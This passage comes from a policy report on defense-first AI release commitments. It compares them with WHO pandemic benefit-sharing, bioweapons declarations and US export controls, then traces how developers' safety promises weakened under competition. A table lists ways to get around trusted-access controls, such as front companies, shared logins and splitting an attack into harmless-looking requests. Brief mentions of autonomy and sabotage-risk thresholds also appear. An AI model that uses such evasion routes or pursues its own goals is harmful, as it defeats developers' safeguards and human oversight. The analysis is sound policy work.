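WHO's members tried to extend the influenza bargain to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025. Under Article 12 (reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025), each participating manufacturer has a target of setting aside 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests it produces during a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer is to donate at least 10 percent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices. The article covers genetic sequence information as well as physical samples, which would close one of the gaps in the influenza framework.

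The system cannot start, though, because countries have not agreed on the annex that would set out its rules. They missed a deadline in May 2026, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that they extended it to May 2027. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports nine rounds of talks since July 2025 without agreement, although negotiators said in November that they had made considerable progress. They plan further rounds from January to March.

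Much of the dispute is about how much to settle in advance. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that almost every regional group at the September talks wanted standard contracts with manufacturers. Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, said there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". Pakistan's delegate, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean region, argued that goodwill and voluntary contributions cannot replace a legal link between access and benefits.

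Cullinan adds that the European Union opposes such contracts. But according to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, the African and European proposals both include legally binding contracts. The two accounts may describe different parts of the dispute. According to Buder, one open question is whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, with WHO negotiating the rest with each company. The EU and other industrialized countries also warn that imposing full obligations on all users from the earliest stage of research could slow research, burden small companies and push users to get pathogens outside the system.

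Both sides can cite the influenza framework. Most of those makers got their combined share down to 10 percent by negotiating individually. Yet at that stage half of the makers that had benefited from the network had not signed, and the industrialized countries fear that strict terms would keep companies out in the same way. The shares are the easier part for outsiders to compare, but if the annex leaves them to negotiation, outsiders will need to see each signed contract to know how the agreed shares compare with WHO's 20 percent target.

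### Weapons declarations without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to send each other a declaration every year. The declaration, since expanded, covers high-security laboratories, biological defense programs, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons work. It is due in April, and a government that sends nothing faces no penalty.

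For most of the convention's history, fewer than half of its members submitted declarations. The share was about four in ten in the late 2010s and slightly more than half by 2023. Each government decides whether to make its declaration public. In the 2010s roughly a third of those submitted were public, so an outsider could read declarations from perhaps one member in eight.

Even a complete set of declarations would not have exposed the worst violation. The Soviet Union submitted declarations from the first round in 1987 while it ran the largest biological weapons program in history, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. Better evidence came from a 1979 anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but years later outside scientists mapped where the victims had been that spring and found that most had been in a narrow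 strip downwind of a military laboratory.

Declarations are still useful, because when a government has to describe its laboratories, others can compare the description with scientific papers, satellite images and the accounts of people who leave. But checking a declaration this way requires information that the government does not control. Anthropic's ledger of flaws has a similar limit, and its entries become much more informative once maintainers publish their own advisories.

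### The protocol that failed in 2001

Starting in 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added enforcement. The spring 2001 draft would have made declarations compulsory, created an organization to send inspectors to randomly chosen declared sites, and let members request an investigation of a suspected violation. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, and the talks collapsed.

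American officials argued that the protocol would fail to catch cheats and would expose honest countries' secrets. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, a small weapons program fits into an ordinary building, and staff can clean equipment before a visit. Inspectors might therefore clear a country that was cheating. They would also see drug companies' trade secrets, mostly in countries with large biotechnology industries, and learn about defenses against biological attack.

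Supporters answered that a check does not need to be perfect. A government that has to declare its sites and receive visitors must keep a false story consistent for years, across many employees and documents, and any visit could expose it. Inspectors were already visiting factories under the chemical weapons treaty, and companies had found ways to protect their secrets. Some critics also suspected that the US government wanted to hide its own work, particularly after the New York Times revealed secret American biological defense projects that September.

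Iraq offers evidence for both sides. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors in Iraq had much wider powers than the protocol would have given them, yet for four years Iraq denied having had an offensive biological program. The inspectors disproved this largely with trade records, which showed that foreign suppliers had sold Iraq about 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted to the program in July 1995. Visits alone had not been enough, as the Americans would have predicted, but inspectors got an answer when they could compare what they saw with sellers' records.

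### Where software differs

Each dose of vaccine can go to only one person, so a pledge of "10 percent of production" sets aside a definite quantity, and UNICEF could count what arrived. A developer can serve the same model to a hospital and an attacker on the same day, so a defense-first pledge instead reserves a period when defenders have access and others don't. The only record of that period is in the company's own logs. Reserving a share of computing power, which is also scarce, would be closer to the influenza contracts, but a hospital with plenty of computing time gains little if everyone else gets the model a few hours later.

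Vaccine makers signed agreements with WHO because they wanted virus samples. As customers, defenders have no similar leverage over AI developers. A government could have more, since it buys models and can make rules, but the US arrangement for early access is voluntary for developers.

The trigger is also harder to copy. WHO can declare a pandemic without a vaccine company's agreement, but no outside body publicly declares that a model has made a capability jump. If a contract waited for the developer to announce one, the most important decision, when the obligations begin, would be left to the company that has to meet them.

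Test purchases carry over to AI better, and they are safer with software. A DNA supplier that fails the test has mailed hazardous material, so testers need careful supervision, while an AI company that wrongly approves a fake security firm can close the account. However, such a test can only show whether the company gives access to someone it should refuse, which is half of a defense-first promise. A tester without a water system to protect can't easily find out whether real water utilities are getting the help they were offered.

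The United States objected to the weapons protocol because it is difficult to judge what a laboratory is for. That objection has less force against defense-first release commitments. A model that finds flaws is just as ambiguous in purpose as a tank of bacteria, but checking who got the model, and when, does not require judging intentions.

The White House directive that led Anthropic to pause Fable 5 and Mythos 5 closely resembles an export ban, because defenders lost access too. Even if a developer signed a contract as firm as the influenza ones, a similar directive could prevent it from giving defenders the promised access.

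Software also develops faster than these institutions act. WHO's members took four years to agree on the influenza framework, and the framework's contracts come up for review at least every four years. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only months. If defenders and a developer began negotiating only after a capability jump, the defenders' head start could end before they agreed on the percentages.

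## What do export controls show?

For decades, governments have restricted sales of goods with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, fermentation tanks and advanced computer chips. Exporters must make sure these goods reach only approved buyers, for approved purposes. A developer that offers trusted access to a model promises much the same. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export rules and publishes enough about its work for outsiders to judge how well the checks perform.

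### From license to inspection

Suppose a Californian company wants to sell a controlled machine to a factory in Malaysia. The company applies to BIS for a license, naming the buyer, the purpose and the end user (whoever will operate the machine). The end user signs a statement promising not to resell the machine or use it for weapons. The company checks the customer against government lists, looks for warning signs such as a buyer with no obvious need for the product, and keeps its records for five years.

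Officials may also visit the factory. In these end-use checks, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), a specialist in the United States picks a risky shipment, and an export control officer goes to see whether the goods are there and what the owner does with them. The officer recommends "favorable" if everything is in order, "unfavorable" if there are signs of misuse or resale, and "unverified" if the officer can't reach a conclusion, for example because nobody can find the business. A failed check also limits the exporter's ability to ship (Diaz Trade Law, *BIS End-Use Checks*), so exporters have a reason to choose their customers carefully.

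A company that discovers its own violation can roughly halve the starting point for a fine by reporting it to BIS. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher. People who break the rules deliberately can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The end-user statement is the weakest part of this chain, because the person with the most reason to lie signs it. A 2023 report by the House Foreign Affairs Committee found that BIS approved most requests to transfer controlled technology to Chinese companies, even though the companies were likely to break their commitments not to share it with China's defense sector (cited in Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

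### How likely is an inspection?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly one post-shipment check for every 17 applications. The chance of a check on any one licensed shipment is probably lower on average, because some checks concern goods that needed no license and one license can cover several shipments. The chance is higher for buyers who look suspicious, because BIS chooses whom to check.

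Few people carry out these checks. There were 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios (2025). They did about 88 percent of the year's checks, or around 135 each if their number stayed the same all year. By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad, and Kessler, who runs BIS, asked Congress for enough money to have 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

A smuggler who makes ten shipments, each with a 6 percent chance of a check, has a 46 percent chance of facing at least one. If inspectors detect the deception only half the time, the chance of getting caught falls to 26 percent. The fines are also low for such odds. A smuggler who pays twice the value of a sale on 6 percent of sales loses 12 percent of revenue on average, so anyone with a bigger profit margin still profits, unless prosecutors also seek prison or confiscation. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*,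 Peters (2026) told Congress that the fines are too low to punish and deter violators. Peters heads enforcement at BIS and was also asking for more resources, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also found the fines too weak to compel better compliance.

The inspector general's audit covered 676 checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that concerned goods at risk of reaching Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 38 of these unfavorable and 94 unverified. The auditors closely examined 157 checks, including all 132 with those ratings, and found that 111 of the 157 lacked supporting documents in BIS's main system. For seven, staff could not find even the officer's trip report. BIS never added 15 of the parties with an unverified rating to its watch list, and it took almost two years to add another.

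The auditors also calculated that checks reach less than 1 percent of exported items. BIS objected that most American exports, such as farm products, fall outside its authority or pose little risk. That is a fair objection to the percentage, but the missing records are harder to justify. About 20 percent of the Russia checks had bad results, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report just under a third for a similar State Department program covering weapons. These rates don't measure how much smuggling occurs, because both programs look for suspicious cases and their failure rates should be higher than the rate among all exports.

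### Servers with the wrong stickers

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. A shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged. The alleged scheme included a deception for each check:

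| Check | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|
| Statements about the end user | The defendants and the buyer's executives prepared false documents naming the buyer as end user |
| The manufacturer's audit, August 2025 | Compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers, but the units on display were non-working replicas |
| The Commerce Department's inspection, December 2025 | The broker Willy Sun and others used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas, and Sun posed as a law firm's assistant |

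Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Another defendant, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third is still at large.

An inspector who compares serial numbers with an invoice is mostly checking that two records match. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers would have exposed the replicas. Similarly, in a trusted access program, a test run through a defender's account is stronger evidence of access than a receipt the defender signed.

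Other cases involve simpler tricks. The Department of Justice says one group named Thai companies as the buyers of servers bound for China. In a Tampa case, the supposed buyer was a real-estate firm that had never completed a deal. The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes alleged false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

Customers can also let others use a chip remotely, without moving it. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), citing CBS News, reports that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. In November 2026, a BIS rule began to require licenses for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other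 countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the same rule added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion.

### Can a chip report where it is?

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. As drafted, it allows verification through inspections, company statements, or signals from the chip itself. The indictment suggests that it is fairly easy to fool inspectors and falsify company statements.

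With the third, a trusted computer sends the chip a random number and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go both ways, a chip that replies in t milliseconds is at most 150 × t km away. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km. A chip in Guangzhou, some 2,600 km away, would need at least about 17 milliseconds. Its owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem closer without extracting the key.

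The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. Even a perfect location check would not identify a customer who rents the chip over the internet, and that customer is the better comparison for someone using a restricted model.

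### Trusted access as a kind of export

A developer that gives vetted defenders a restricted model runs a small export-control system, with approval tiers instead of the government's categories of goods and buyers.

| Export controls | Trusted access | How someone could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| License application | Application with business records and references | Set up a front company |
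| End-user statement | Terms that allow only authorized security work | Lie about who authorized it |
| Ban on resale | Ban on sharing accounts or serving unapproved customers | Share a login or sell the model's answers |
| End-use check | Review of the customer's requests | Split an attack into harmless-looking requests |

Diversion is harder for the developer to detect in one respect, because a security firm that lends its login to somebody else keeps its own access and nothing goes missing. When a server is moved from a warehouse in Malaysia to Guangzhou, an inspector can notice that it is gone. The developer has other advantages over the inspector. If it keeps logs, it can search every request instead of visiting a few sites a year. It can also close an account within seconds, although it cannot take back a working attack that the customer has already copied.

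Export controls also have a version of the approved-customer list. In 2007, BIS created Validated End-User status, which let named companies in China receive specified goods without a new license for each shipment. In return, the companies accepted vetting, record-keeping and visits by US officials. The arrangement saved time for customers that officials already knew well and let BIS concentrate on the others. In January 2025, a rule adapted the status for certain data centers and placed controls on the weights of some closed AI models, as Export Compliance Daily reported. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

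In September 2025, BIS revoked the status for several chip factories in China. In its annual report, the bureau calls the earlier treatment of Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories there a "loophole" and welcomes the new license controls on their capacity and technology. The factories lost their status because policy had changed, and BIS did not need to show that they had broken any rule. But it gave them 120 days before the revocation took effect. The terms for Anthropic's approved defenders include no such notice period, although a power company that has built its security work around a model might need one. A sensible rule could allow immediate suspension for suspected misuse and require notice for any other change.

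### The no-undercut rule

Refusing a sale achieves little if the buyer can get the same goods from another country. Members of the Australia Group, in which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, therefore notify each other when they refuse a sale. Before another member approves an essentially identical sale to the same buyer, it has to consult the one that refused.

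Suppose Germany blocks the sale of a fermentation tank to a company, and six months later the company asks an Italian supplier for a similar one. Italy has to ask Germany about the refusal before issuing a license. Germany may have intelligence that Italy lacks, such as evidence linking the buyer to a weapons laboratory. The rule gives Germany no veto, so Italy can still approve the sale, but it can't undercut Germany unknowingly or without discussing it with Germany first. The Missile Technology Control Regime, whose 35 members restrict exports of missiles and their parts, has a similar rule.

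The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and a much wider range of dual-use goods, is weaker. Its 42 members report refusals but do not have to consult anyone before approving a sale that another member refused. For the more sensitive dual-use goods, a member that approves such a sale within three years of the refusal has to tell the others within 60 days, but the goods may have shipped by then. Under CoCom, the Cold War body that Wassenaar replaced, any member could block a sale.

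Little public evidence shows that no-undercut rules have restrained competitors. Members keep notices of refusal confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many sales a second country dropped after a consultation. Members have also failed to send notices. In 2002, the US Government Accountability Office found that the United States had not notified the Australia Group of 27 refusals over about six years. The European Union has a comparable rule for arms exports and publishes yearly numbers of refusals and consultations. These show that governments use the rule, but not how often it changes their decisions.

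Missile export controls provide some indirect evidence. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile in the early 1990s after European suppliers withdrew and the United States applied pressure, and many analysts partly credit the missile export-control regime. In the same period, China, which was not a member of the regime, supplied missiles to Pakistan. Allies can also set different controls on goods they have not all agreed to withhold. According to BIS's own annual report, American controls on chip-making equipment still do not match those of some partners.

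### Could AI developers adopt it?

The easier version would apply to customers. Suppose Anthropic refuses an applicant for trusted access because it forged its client references. Anthropic would notify the other developers, and OpenAI would ask about the refusal before giving the same applicant a comparable model. At present, a fake security firm that one company refuses can simply apply to another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities, so they already have a channel they could use to report refusals.

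A more ambitious version would cover releases. A developer that holds back a model after a capability jump would notify the others, and each would consult it before making an equivalent model generally available. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to consult Anthropic before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, if GPT-5.5 counted as equivalent to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI could have argued that it did not, because Epoch AI's index put GPT-5.5 clearly behind. Developers would need to agree in advance on the test and score that define equivalence, much as the Australia Group defines "essentially identical" sales. The rule also would not bind companies that had not joined, such as a maker of open-weight models that wants to catch up.

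Both versions raise antitrust questions. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, which can include jointly refusing to serve a customer or jointly holding back a product. A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Consultations about releases would be especially risky, since companies would learn each other's plans while under heavy pressure to get ahead.

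The antitrust risk is lower if companies exchange facts and then decide separately. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. When a developer refuses an applicant, a neutral body could pass the reason and the evidence to other developers, leave out prices and release dates, and let the applicant correct mistakes. Otherwise, one developer's error could shut an honest security firm out of every restricted model.

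To coordinate releases, the companies would probably need a government's involvement. They could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge their plan. The Defense Production Act goes further and gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they follow a voluntary agreement made under government supervision. More simply, each developer could commit publicly, on its own, to wait a set number of days and explain its decision before releasing a model equivalent to one that a competitor has restricted. The antitrust risk would be much smaller because there would be no agreement between competitors.

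### The rule that caught defenders

In December 2013, Wassenaar's members added controls aimed at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. The members defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections in order to extract data or run outside instructions. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the "technology", or technical information, needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

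The control on technology for developing intrusion software also affected defenders. A researcher who reports a serious flaw often has to explain how an attack on it works, and that explanation could count as controlled technology. If the researcher and vendor were in different countries, the report could be an export that needed a license. A company whose security team worked in several countries could face the same problem with its internal messages.

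When BIS proposed its version of the controls in May 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. The proposal drew hundreds of comments, many of them hostile, and BIS did not adopt it. Other members had already put the controls into effect. That September, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate flaws so that vendors can fix them, because Japan's rules were difficult to comply with. A student in England left exploits out of his published dissertation, partly because of the controls. There are few such cases, and most of the burden that companies described in 2015 was a forecast.

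In December 2017, after the United States pressed for changes, the members exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The vulnerability exemption covers finding a flaw, reporting it, and analyzing it with the people responsible for fixing it. The incident exemption covers information that responders need to deal with an attack. Defenders had waited four years for this wording. The United States' own version of the controls took effect only in March 2022.

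AI developers' filters can make the same mistake, and looser rules for vetted users help only people who have applied and been approved. The 2017 exemptions protect anyone doing the permitted work, including a volunteer maintainer who has never applied to a program. They are hard to copy exactly, because a filter can check a request but not how its author will use the answer. But a developer could commit to letting any maintainer who proves control of a project discuss reported flaws in it, and to publishing how often its filters block such requests. After a capability jump, that would be more useful than waiting four years for better wording.

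### Who issues the license?

An exporter has to persuade an official who earns nothing from the sale, while an AI developer writes its own criteria, decides who meets them and collects revenue from those it approves. No agency fines a developer for breaking its own rules, so it can't get a lighter penalty by reporting itself. The closest thing to an outside license is Anthropic's highest tier, where the US government helps review each application.

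Government licensing also produces some kinds of public evidence that trusted access does not. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, while the legal benchmark is 90 days. Since August 2025, the law has also required BIS to send congressional committees a yearly report on applications involving certain entities in countries under a US arms embargo (Thompson Hine, 2025). Developers could publish how many trusted-access applications they receive, approve and refuse, and how long each decision takes, without naming applicants.

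Those figures would also cover delivery, which export controls mostly ignore. A license permits a sale but does not require it, so an exporter can follow every rule and never deliver a machine. A developer with equally strict controls could keep its model from every attacker and still break a defense-first promise by leaving the water utilities it had promised to help waiting for an answer.

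## How have earlier safety promises weakened under competition?

AI developers can change their own safety promises whenever they like, and several have done so since 2023. Most of those promises were about testing dangerous models or holding them back, and had little to do with helping defenders. But the same companies made them under similar pressure from rivals, and they are old enough to show how such promises weaken. Companies have missed targets without saying so, added exceptions that depend on what rivals do, redefined what triggers a commitment, edited the text without announcing it, and replaced promises with ones that are easier to keep.

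### Missed targets

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (chips and time on them) over four years. OpenAI did not publish its total, so outsiders could not calculate the amount. The promise also covered only a share of the compute secured by the day of the announcement. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that amount would fall to 10% of the total by July 2024 and just over 1% by July 2027.

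People who spoke to Fortune in May 2024 said the team never got close to its promised 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Both of the team's leaders left that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. The pledge's four-year period has not ended, and OpenAI could count safety research elsewhere in the company toward the total, but it published no such count at the time.

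In July 2023, Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without one, and within days anyone with a free account could use it. Google published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one after that. It explained that the March version was "experimental" and that the report would come with the general release. A developer that had promised defenders a head start could use the same argument to open a "preview" to everyone and claim that the head start had not ended.

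At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies on severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies joined the commitments later. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI, counted only 12 companies with such a policy in early 2026, so at least eight signatories still had none. xAI published a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but it missed that date without explanation and finished in August 2025. That same month, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them.

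Anthropic, by contrast, reported a missed date that outsiders could hardly have discovered. Its log of policy changes includes an October 2024 admission that it had completed a round of safety tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The company also lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

### Exceptions for rivals

In December 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. Under it, OpenAI would release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. On 15 April 2025, it added an exception. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase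 the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic already had an exception of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more dangerous models require. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception is in footnote 17 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If Anthropic used it, the company would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

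Both exceptions let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI must still be more protective than the rival that triggered its exception, whereas Anthropic's exception set no minimum standard and could apply before the rival had released anything.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work could not keep up. Under the more specific May 2025 version, if a model in training matched one that needed stricter security, Anthropic would pause until that security was in place.

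On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a set of measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

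In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals, which it said were not "hard commitments". By April it had met two of the goals: launching ambitious research projects on security and completing an internal report. These are real steps, but starting a research project is much easier than stopping the training of a model.

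In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting its policy. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

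Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and later became more positive. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Anthropic also kept its existing protections. But they noted that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not follow. Now it begins with weaker ones and adds more if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

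Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In the comments, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy as binding. Another commenter said people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this, and that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation.

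The critics are right that a company that can remove a promise whenever it becomes inconvenient has only described its current intentions, and that it should say so when it makes the promise. Karnofsky is right that the footnote had made the pause conditional since 2024, but few people rely on a footnote when employees tell them the commitment is firmer.

Williams and Freund wrote that some people trust Anthropic's commitments less because of the change, and have complained that the company made the pause look more binding than it was. They wrote that Anthropic's ability to win back that trust depends on whether it follows through on the new policy.

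### Thresholds that move

A company can also weaken a promise by changing what triggers it. Until February 2026, one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy was a model's ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had made the risks of a model pursuing its own goals acceptably low. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in a new version of the policy.

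The replacement threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic has since revised this twice. In April, it specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it addressed the case where AI tools greatly speed up research while other factors slow it down. For example, if the tools double the pace of progress but a chip shortage halves it, the overall pace stays the same and the model does not cross the threshold.

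Anthropic gave a reasonable explanation for the July change, which is that it wants the threshold to catch a runaway acceleration and has found that hard to define. But each revision ruled out an interpretation under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner. Anthropic also published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, which the old policy did not require, so it did not use the uncertainty to avoid the subject entirely.

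In May 2025, Anthropic activated the safeguards under its stricter security standard for the first time. That same month, it narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that run its models. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the biological threats it had in mind were more likely to come from many users getting past its filters.

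Williams and Freund note that the February rewrite also removed references to cyber operations, and that Anthropic didn't explain why. The 2025 version had listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, and Anthropic had said it would consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with advanced skills. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which did something very similar, six weeks after removing the references. According to flyingpenguin's timeline, Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic the day the new policy took effect.

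That coincidence is not evidence of a motive, since a full rewrite takes time. Anthropic still assesses cyber risks under a separate framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53 and other rules. An outsider who followed only the better-known policy could have concluded that the company had stopped assessing those risks.

### Edits without an announcement

In January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. After journalists at The Intercept noticed, OpenAI said it had wanted clearer rules and still prohibited people from using its models to develop weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among developers that once banned military work but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

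In March 2025, The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies' policies, found that Anthropic had removed its 2023 White House commitments from its website. Anthropic said it remained committed to them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. Without the watchdog, few people would have known to ask about the removal.

Anthropic now publishes a log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, with marked-up copies for many of them. The log is most useful for small revisions. For the largest change, the February 2026 rewrite, it has a short description and a link to Anthropic's reasons, but no marked-up copy. Outside trackers can compare saved versions, but this only detects changes in wording. OpenAI could have left its 20 percent pledge online unchanged without giving the team the promised chips, and comparing versions would not have revealed it.

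Summaries can also differ from the policies they describe. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its transparency page in July that its risk reports were "subject to review by independent external parties". The policy requires that review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information important for judging the risk, although a trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request a review at other times. On the same page, Anthropic described Glasswing's original members but not the roughly 150 organizations it had added in June.

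### How much was competition to blame?

The evidence that competition caused these changes varies a great deal.

| Case | Company's reason | Evidence of competition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 percent, 2023–24 | No public explanation of the shortfall | A departing team leader wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" |
| Seoul deadline, February 2025 | Usually none | Little |
| Google's late report, March 2025 | The release was experimental | A Google product head linked faster launches to keeping up with the industry |
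| OpenAI's exception, April 2025 | A rival might release a risky system | OpenAI's own wording |
| Anthropic's pause, February 2026 | Rivals, unclear tests and politics | Anthropic's own wording |

Anthropic blamed competition most directly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic changed its promise because it feared pausing while careless developers continued, though it wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen".

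Fear of careless rivals is also hard to separate from commercial interest. If Anthropic paused, it would lose sales as well as influence over safety, and one commenter on Karnofsky's post complained that others had overlooked the financial stake of Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic's reasoning would be more convincing if it had shown how far behind it expected to fall after a pause of, say, three months.

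Companies can also hold back models despite competition. In early August 2026, OpenAI delayed its Astra model after safety tests showed it had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Days later, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refused fewer security tasks.

### Scoring the White House commitments

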